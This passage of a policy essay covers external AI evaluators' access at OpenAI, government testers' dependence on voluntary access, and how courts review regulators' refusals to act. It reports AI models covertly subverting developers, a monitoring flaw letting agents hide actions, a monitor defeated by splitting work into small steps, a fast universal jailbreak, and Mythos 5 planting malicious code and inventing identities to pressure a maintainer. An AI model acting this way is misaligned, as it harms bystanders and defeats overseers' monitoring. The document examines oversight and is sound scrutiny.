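Yet one of its own evaluations that summer ran on stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, though they expected more transparency in future.

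### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access | Publication |
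|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed only in outline | No end date in OpenAI's description | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general statement that assessors may publish their findings |
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, six people | Relevant code and data, training results, saved versions of models, approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, including evidence |
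| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and debugging models | No end date in OpenAI's description | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

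These terms give outsiders much more than a week with a finished model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the agreements in his newsletter thezvi, thought people should be happy that OpenAI had made them at all, with credible partners and without being forced to. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

The four evaluators' arrangements still fall well short of Altman's pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches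 Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably make an employee with a complaint about management hesitate to approach the team.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more people and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may also suggest names, but that OpenAI makes the selection.

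Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was out of action for two weeks, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, the outage stays out of the report. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

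METR's scope is narrower than the one it proposed in October, which was a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) METR sets its own priorities within the run it examines, but OpenAI chose that run, so METR can't tell the public whether other runs went worse.

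Goodfire's work looks least like an outside check, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compared it to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it would be odd to call it independent scrutiny.

He also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was Amodei's stated purpose for embedded evaluators. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord is so unspecific. The company's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

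### The dismissed researchers and Apollo's complaint

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three said that the November terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted, and that the company was retreating from Altman's commitment.

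One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during Balesni's last week there. Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Nobody had a good answer. The three had just lost their jobs and may judge OpenAI harshly, but Balesni's account fits the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators later published.

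The dismissals also affect what evaluators can learn from staff. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees now know that sharing information with an outside safety project can end in dismissal. Some will tell Apollo less as a result, and Apollo will be unable to measure how much they leave out.

Apollo accepted its pilot knowing that it fell short. It had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The plan was to assess four claims:

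- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that the "one part of one model's training" that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained about in December is reinforcement learning. Going by Meinke's description, Apollo could say something about the first claim, but only for that stage of that model's training. It could say little about the third, because that claim concerns what models did when OpenAI's staff used them for work.

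Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and called it disappointing that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. He said that evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

Much of this is compatible with Meinke's complaint, since the largest run is still a single run. That run appears to be the one OpenAI gave METR. If so, two assessments with quite different questions now rely on much the same evidence.

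OpenAI hasn't specified what Meinke got wrong. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI rejected something Apollo needs or hasn't decided yet. Transluce's agreement handles this problem better than anything Apollo has announced, because Transluce will publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A similar list from Apollo would settle much of the dispute.

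Nightingale's researchers called Apollo's access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result. That result would be honest, but OpenAI could still point out that six specialists had spent four months in its offices without finding that its models subvert their developers.

### Is it enough to disclose a redaction?

Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This differs from redacting for security. For example, an evaluator might find that a company's monitor misses 40% of harmful actions when an agent splits its work into very small steps. A security redaction would remove the description of the technique so that attackers couldn't copy it, but readers would still learn that the monitor is weak. Removing the 40% figure would hide the finding itself.

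A company can give the same reasons for removing an unfavourable finding as for removing confidential information. It can argue that the finding shows attackers what to target, or reveals how a proprietary system performs. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A ban on redacting unfavourable findings therefore has little effect while the company alone decides what counts as confidential.

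The security argument should also weaken once the company has fixed the flaw. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, yet the public still received only the summary. The full report could describe code that OpenAI still uses, and METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. These may be good reasons to withhold the report, but outsiders cannot judge whether they are.

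Evaluators put a lot of weight on the right to disclose that material was redacted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers therefore know that an evaluator who saw the redacted material thinks they can rely on the rest.

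The right is most useful when the redactions were harmless. When they weren't, the evaluator can warn that OpenAI removed evidence that mattered, and readers will know the report is incomplete. But they can't check whether the missing evidence concerned a small gap or a serious one, or whether OpenAI had a sound reason for removing it.

That requires someone other than the company's management to see both versions. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about redactions to the committee. This is the strongest safeguard in the four agreements, although the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation and Transluce mentions no power to restore a deleted passage.

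Evaluators may also soften a report before the company sees it. METR and Redwood acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting their report on the Hugging Face incident, they considered the risk that it would deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings, but a redaction notice would not reveal any softening that the evaluators chose themselves.

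## Government testers that depend on voluntary access

CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British government testers, get access to models by agreement with developers, as METR and Apollo do. Neither government body can order a developer to hand a model over.

### What the agreements promise

The American agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. According to SC Media, these gave the institute a framework for testing new models before and after release and sending the companies safety feedback. Such memoranda normally record what the parties intend to do, and courts usually can't enforce them.

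In May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI also renegotiated the 2024 agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not specify which terms changed. The public knows these agreements mainly from such announcements.

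The UK AI Security Institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations" in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and promised no new powers (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

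The British government doesn't routinely disclose which models UK AISI can test. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it the same early access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Yet in June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had early access to Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Some models may be more sensitive than others, but if ministers mostly mention the access UK AISI received, outsiders can't work out how often developers refuse it.

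An advantage of voluntary access is that developers may share more with a tester they trust than a law would require. OpenAI gave UK AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its guardrails against cyberattacks. The model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

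Depending on a developer's goodwill can lead government testers, like private evaluators, to soften their reports. UK AISI has nonetheless published results unflattering to developers, including a detailed study of Mythos 5 attacking real people's software during a test.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on pre-release testing on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that the order lets the federal government vet the most advanced models, on a voluntary basis, for up to a month before release. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that agencies including the Treasury and the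 National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to design the scheme.

Participation is voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order encourages developers to give early access to the government and "trusted partners", and expressly disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance system. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), points out that the order still establishes, among other things, a government-run review period and classified benchmarks administered by the NSA.

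Secret benchmarks make some sense, since a developer could train its model to do well on a published test, and an attacker could learn from one. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government holds every company to the same standard. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by September concern was growing about the administration's failure to publish its AI security framework.

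Developers also had reason to doubt how voluntary the system was. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How UK AISI lost access and got it back

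Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations on 1 September 2026. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. A British government source told the Financial Times that security officials feared the start of a trend. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the report, added that some officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic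 to hold the model back. Anthropic declined to comment.

That month, Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. In the passage Kelly quotes, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". Anthropic therefore hadn't singled out UK AISI, but the passage doesn't explain why it had excluded all organisations outside the US. According to Mint, de Zoete also stressed that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

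In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee's request to meet UK AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House cyber director had asked for UK AISI to wait for US testing. Politico's sources were a senior US official and one other person, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard.

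On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that Britain had worked with Washington to retain UK AISI's early access. Asked how durable this was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In November UK AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported.

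Several of the most important facts rest on people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete |
| Only US organisations had the model | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Two unnamed people who spoke to Politico, one of them a US official, and an unnamed British official |
| Its purpose was to secure American systems first | The unnamed US official |
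| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Nobody directly; Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied |
| The US reversed its policy | The Telegraph; Narayan publicly confirmed the renewed access |

If the US already had a policy of reviewing models first, as the official said, it is odd that UK AISI had never missed an Anthropic model before. The Americans may always have reviewed models first without anyone noticing, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. The policy is also hard to reconcile with an April 2024 agreement in which, according to the AI Security Institute, the British and American institutes committed to testing models jointly and sharing access to them.

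An incident in July may be another reason for the refusal. During one of UK AISI's own hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. A developer might well hesitate to send a stronger model to the same testers after that. But none of the officials or companies has publicly linked the incident to the refusal, and Anthropic and UK AISI published their investigations of it on the same day in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in other developers' models, so the incident alone wouldn't explain why Anthropic was the one to refuse.

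### The European Commission's talks

The European Commission did not yet have enforcement powers when it discussed access with OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026. OpenAI approached the Commission and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was too early to speculate about access to Anthropic's Mythos.

A journalist asked Regnier whether the Commission had requested Mythos, and he avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic was refusing a request, negotiating over one, or waiting for the Commission to make one.

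The Commission hadn't decided which of its bodies would use OpenAI's model, and Regnier gave no specifics about how they would keep it secure. A developer could reasonably want to know both before sharing a powerful hacking tool. OpenAI also risked less by sharing access, because it had already released GPT-5.5 to the public behind safeguards, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos to selected partners.

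Even so, UK AISI had already tested Mythos by then, while the EU's ENISA had to wait until September. UK AISI probably did better, despite having no legal powers, because it had spent three years building relationships with developers and could show that it knew how to run the tests.

### The unfinished test of GPT-5.5

UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that access can end before a tester has answered the question that matters most to the public. The institute found that the model was the world's most capable at individual hacking tasks and could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

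OpenAI was releasing a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, so its safeguards mattered a lot. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had brought in confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI couldn't properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

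The public can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-5.5 had dangerous abilities and that experts could break an earlier set of safeguards within a day. For the safeguards on the released product, it has to rely on statements from OpenAI and testers OpenAI chose. Shakeel Hashim concluded in the Transformer article that outsiders could not know whether the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might work, and that monitoring and account bans gave some further protection.

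Transformer doesn't explain what stopped UK AISI from finishing. OpenAI might have refused, the launch date might have left too little time, or there might have been a technical problem. The gap in the evidence is the same in each case. The public would have learned a good deal from six more hours of expert work on the final version. UK AISI could ask for those hours, but it had no power to delay the launch until it got them.

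### Who should justify a refusal made on request

If Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI because the White House asked it to, each could hold the other responsible for the decision. Anthropic could say it was respecting its government's wishes, and the White House could say it had only made a request and the company had decided.

Formally, the decision was Anthropic's. It controlled the model, the June order did not require preclearance, and none of the reports describes the cyber office's request as legally binding.

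However, Anthropic had good reason to think that refusing the White House would hurt it. The government had forced its best models offline in June, and the Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* cites a Politico report that described the companies as having to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and displeasing the White House. UK AISI regained early access to Anthropic's models within weeks of the reported reversal, which suggests that Washington's wishes mattered a great deal.

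The main counterevidence is that OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If the request already covered Astra and the Americans hadn't finished with it, a company could evidently refuse it. If the request came later, it can't explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The date and wording of the request would settle much of this, but neither the White House nor the companies have published them.

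It seems fairest to ask the White House and Anthropic each about its own part. The White House could explain why British testing had to wait for the security of American systems, and how long its reviews take. Anthropic could say whether it received a request about Mythos, whether it felt free to refuse, and whether it would otherwise have shared the model. It could answer these questions without revealing anything about how Mythos works.

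Nobody with an interest in the answers can currently demand them. Byrne's committee can question de Zoete and British ministers, but they didn't make the decision. Congress could question the cyber director's office but has less reason to worry about a British institute.

A formal order would at least have given critics a decision to examine. When the government imposed export controls in June, everyone knew who had issued the directive and when it took effect, and Anthropic could publicly dispute the grounds for it. With an informal request, the White House could get much the same result from a company without publicly taking responsibility for the decision.

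## When courts will review a regulator's refusal to act

Someone who asks a US agency to investigate a company usually can't challenge the agency's refusal in court, although the company can usually challenge a fine. British and EU courts are more willing to review some refusals, but a requester who wins there may only get a second refusal with better reasons.

### Discretion and "law to apply"

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how US federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It allows people harmed by an agency's action, or by its failure to act, to go to court. But under section 701(a), courts can't review a decision if another statute rules out review, as Congress has done for most export-control decisions, or if the decision is "committed to agency discretion by law" (section 701(a)(2)).

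The second exception is puzzling, because section 706 of the same Act requires courts to set aside any "abuse of discretion". Nearly every agency decision involves some discretion. If that alone prevented review, no court could find that an agency had abused its discretion.

The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane highway that would have destroyed 26 of the 342 acres of a park in Memphis. Federal law prohibited this unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. The Secretary didn't explain why he thought the project met these conditions.

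The Court called section 701(a)(2) a "very narrow exception" for rare statutes written so broadly that a court has "no law to apply". The highway statutes gave judges law to apply, because judges could ask whether the Secretary had reasonably believed that every other route posed unusual problems. He didn't have to make formal findings, but the Court refused to rely on explanations the government had written for the lawsuit and ordered a review of the full record he had when he decided.

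Even a phrase that sounds like a standard can fail this test. A brief by the US Department of Justice describes a statute that let a Secretary waive a three-year ownership rule if there were "adequate assurances". The trial court found no meaningful standard for judging whether assurances were adequate, and an appeals court agreed that courts could not review the refusal to waive the rule.

### The prisoners' request in *Heckler v. Chaney*

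The leading case on refusals to act began when prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had approved the drugs for medical uses but not for executions. The prisoners argued that nobody had tested the drugs for executions and that untrained staff would probably administer them, so death might be neither quick nor painless. They asked the FDA to put warnings on the labels, tell manufacturers and prisons that the drugs should not be used for executions, arrange to seize prison supplies, and recommend prosecuting anyone who knowingly supplied the drugs for that use.

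The FDA's commissioner refused in writing. He thought the agency's jurisdiction was unclear and that it shouldn't interfere with state criminal justice anyway. He wrote that even if its jurisdiction were clear, the FDA could decline to act under its "inherent discretion". The agency generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud, and he saw neither.

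The prisoners lost in the trial court but won on appeal. The appeals court held that an FDA policy statement gave it law to apply. The statement described the agency as "obligated" to investigate widespread or dangerous unapproved uses of drugs. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), but Justice Marshall rejected the majority's reasoning.

Justice Rehnquist wrote for the other eight. *Overton Park* had concerned an approval, he pointed out, under a statute with clear conditions. For refusals to enforce the law, he thought courts should start from the opposite presumption, that they can't review the decision. His argument can be laid out as five premises:

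1. An agency can't pursue every violation. It has to weigh its budget, its priorities and its chances of success, and it can do this better than a court.
2. An agency that refuses to act generally doesn't use its power to coerce anyone, so it doesn't threaten the liberty and property that courts often protect.
3. When an agency acts, its action gives a court something to examine.
4. A refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone, which has long belonged to the executive.
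5. Courts had traditionally left these refusals alone, and Congress didn't intend the APA to change that.

He concluded that a refusal is presumptively unreviewable unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion.

### How well the argument holds up

The point about resources is the most persuasive. Justice Brennan, who agreed with Rehnquist, added that hundreds of agencies make isolated decisions not to act every day. But this is a better argument for light review than for none. Marshall would have reviewed the FDA's refusal and upheld it, because the alleged misuse affected only about 200 people and the agency had more pressing problems. Under his approach, an agency that pretended to be short of resources could lose. However, agencies would also have to defend many more refusals in court, even if they won nearly all of them.

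Rehnquist compared this deference to the courts' practice of accepting agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. The Supreme Court largely abandoned that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), but the ruling left agencies free to set priorities.

The point about coercion concerns only the company that an agency might regulate. Marshall replied that Congress created agencies partly because government inaction can be just as devastating as government action. A regulator's failure to act against an unsafe drug can injure patients even though it coerces nobody.

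The argument that a refusal gives a court nothing to examine is also odd here, because the commissioner had sent the prisoners a letter explaining his refusal. A court would have less to examine if an agency gave no reasons, but refusing review for that reason would let the agency benefit from its silence.

Marshall pointed out that courts do step in when a prosecution is vindictive. This only partly answers the comparison with prosecutors, because his main examples involved defendants who had been treated unfairly, not members of the public who wanted someone else charged. His better point was that prosecutions mostly punish past crimes, while a request to a safety regulator usually aims to prevent future harm to people Congress meant to protect.

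The tradition was also weaker than Rehnquist suggested. Of the four Supreme Court cases he cited for it, only one involved an administrative agency. Marshall listed about two dozen lower-court cases in which judges had reviewed agencies' refusals to act, although some concerned refusals to make rules.

The premises justify giving agencies a lot of leeway, but they don't show that courts should usually refuse review. Marshall hoped that later courts would treat the presumption against review as a relic of an unusual case. Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, offered a range of legitimate grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce the law. But the presumption survived, and a requester now has to overcome it.

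### What overcomes the presumption

Courts are most likely to review a refusal when a statute requires the agency to act. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a union member wanted the Secretary of Labor to challenge a union election. The law said the Secretary "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue if he found probable cause of a violation. The Supreme Court allowed review, and Rehnquist accepted in *Chaney* that this wording gave courts a standard to apply.

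The FDA's statute "authorized" investigations but didn't require them. It also prohibited misbranded drugs, but the majority called that prohibition irrelevant to whether the FDA had to enforce it. The policy statement didn't help the prisoners either, because it was vague and belonged to a rule the FDA had never adopted. By the same reasoning, Congress could ban dangerous AI models and still leave a regulator free to ignore a report of such a model.

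The majority did not decide whether courts could review a refusal based only on an agency's mistaken belief that it has no jurisdiction, or a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that the agency abandons its legal duties. Brennan thought courts could also review a refusal to enforce a regulation still in force, or a refusal made in return for a bribe.

In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after learning that he was gay, under a law that let its director dismiss any employee whenever he thought it advisable in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that this wording ruled out an ordinary APA claim, but it allowed the employee's constitutional claims to proceed because Congress hadn't clearly barred them.

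Courts also treat refusals to make a general rule differently from refusals to enforce. Requests for rules are rarer and more often depend on questions of law, and agencies have to explain publicly why they deny them. A group of private organisations had asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that it had no power to do so, and that regulating would be unwise even if it did. Massachusetts and other states joined the organisations in challenging the refusal in court. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the US Supreme Court (2007) held that courts can review such refusals, although the review is "extremely limited and highly deferential". It rejected both of the agency's answers, the second because the reasons had too little to do with the question the agency had to decide under the statute.

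If a court won't review an agency's refusal to test one model, the person who asked for the test could therefore ask the agency for a rule that requires testing of all similar models. That would take far longer and would work only if the agency had the power to make such a rule.

*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) lets a court order an agency to act, rather than just review its refusal, only if the law requires the agency to take a discrete action. Environmentalists complained that the Bureau of Land Management let off-road vehicles damage land it was supposed to keep fit for wilderness protection. The claim failed because the law required the bureau to protect the land but let it choose how. Similarly, if a statute gives a regulator six months to answer a petition, a court can order it to answer but not to grant the petition.

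In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court held that courts could review the government's decision to end a programme that protected about 700,000 immigrants, brought to the US as children, from deportation. The government had argued that the programme was just a policy of not enforcing the law, but the Court pointed out that officials had set up a process for deciding applications, and that successful applicants could get permission to work and other benefits. The Court overturned the decision because the government hadn't properly considered keeping part of the programme or how much people relied on it. A government scheme that vetted researchers and gave them access to models would resemble this programme more than the FDA's refusal, at least if officials tried to close it.

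### Britain and the milk producers

The British approach comes from a dispute over milk prices. Producers in south-east England had to sell their milk to a national board, which paid different prices in different regions. They received 1.19 pence a gallon more than producers in the far west because they were closer to their customers. Transport costs had risen, and they thought the difference should be about 3.5 pence. Their representative had raised the issue on the board 15 times, but the other regions outvoted them.

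*R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968) concerned an Act of Parliament that provided for an independent committee to investigate complaints "if the Minister in any case so directs". The minister refused to send the committee one complaint, and an official wrote that the minister had "unfettered discretion" to refuse. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that view by four votes to one.

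Lord Reid explained that Parliament must have intended the minister to use his discretion to promote "the policy and objects of the Act". The minister could refuse a frivolous or repetitive complaint. But he couldn't refuse this one on the ground that it raised wide issues, since the committee existed to investigate such issues. Fear of embarrassment if the committee agreed with the producers would also have been a bad reason.

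The minister's lawyers argued that he needn't give reasons, and that a court couldn't question his decision if he gave none. Lord Pearce replied that if everything seemed to favour referring a complaint, and the minister refused without explanation, a court could infer that he had no good reason. A later House of Lords case, *Lonrho* (1989), suggests that the known facts must point overwhelmingly towards a different decision before a court will draw that inference. A British minister who gives no reasons therefore takes some risk, but mainly when the requester already has a very strong case.

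The producers' victory did not get them better prices. Eight days after the judgment, the minister told Parliament that he was sending the complaint to the committee, according to Hansard (1968), the official record of its debates. A new minister decided not to implement the committee's recommendations, writing in Hansard (1969) that many producers in the west would have suffered significant losses. The courts had never claimed the power to decide that question. The producers did get an independent investigation, a published report and a public explanation, none of which the prisoners in *Chaney* could obtain through the courts.

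Under *Padfield*, a statute that allows an official to act can limit the official's freedom to refuse, because judges consider the statute's purpose. But British judges give investigators more leeway than *Padfield* might suggest. In *Corner House* (2008), the Law Lords upheld the Serious Fraud Office's decision to drop a corruption inquiry into arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to end security cooperation. They stressed that courts should overturn such decisions only in exceptional cases.

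### Two kinds of complaint to the European Commission

A person's rights when the European Commission declines to act depend heavily on the complaint procedure. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), Star Fruit, a Brussels fruit trader that couldn't get its bananas into France, asked the Commission to bring proceedings against France for breaking the EEC Treaty. A Commission official replied that the relevant departments would take the necessary measures and keep the company informed. Star Fruit then sued the Commission for failing to act.

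The European Court of Justice dismissed the case without deciding whether France had broken the law. The Commission had discretion over whether to start proceedings against a member state, so private parties had no right to make it take a particular position. The proceedings also wouldn't have been of "direct and individual concern" to the company, which is the usual requirement for challenging an EU measure addressed to somebody else. Lenz (1988), in the advisory *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Lenz*, added that such a lawsuit would bring France's conduct before a court without first giving France the chance to respond and correct it, which the treaty guaranteed.

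Companies that complain about unfair competition get more review from the courts. After BMW's Italian subsidiary ended its contract with Automec, a car dealer near Treviso, Automec complained to the European Commission that BMW was breaking competition law. The Commission declined to investigate, explaining that Italian courts were already hearing the dispute and could award damages, which the Commission could not.

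In *Automec Srl v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), the EU's Court of First Instance held that the Commission could set its own priorities and didn't have to investigate a complaint. But it did have to examine the complaint carefully and give reasons specific to the case, not just declare that the complaint lacked sufficient "Community interest". It had to weigh the importance of the alleged violation, the chance of proving it and the amount of investigation required. Judges could then check the decision for mistakes of fact or law, obvious errors of judgement and misuse of powers.

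Automec lost because the Commission had done all this. Even a complainant who wins can't get an order requiring the Commission to re-examine the complaint, as the court confirmed in *Ladbroke Racing v Commission* (1995). The court can only annul the rejection, and the Commission must then decide how to comply with the judgment.

*Automec* is some of the best evidence against Rehnquist's view that limited resources make refusals unsuitable for review. The Commission had thousands of cases pending and warned that a duty to investigate every complaint would let companies set its priorities. The court accepted this concern but still required the Commission to give reasons that the court could check. But the decision rests partly on regulations that gave competition complainants rights, including the right to learn why the Commission intended to reject their complaint and to respond. Star Fruit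 had no comparable rights, and someone complaining under another EU law may not have them either.

### One request in three systems

Suppose a university researcher finds that a popular AI model gives dangerous chemical advice in Swahili but refuses the same questions in English. The researcher repeats the experiment and asks a regulator to test the model. A month later the regulator replies that it "will not be taking this further" and gives no reasons.

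CAISI and UK AISI can't order such a test, so for the United States and Britain we have to imagine a regulator whose statute lets it "test any model that could endanger the public". In the EU, the AI Office already has the power to evaluate general-purpose models.

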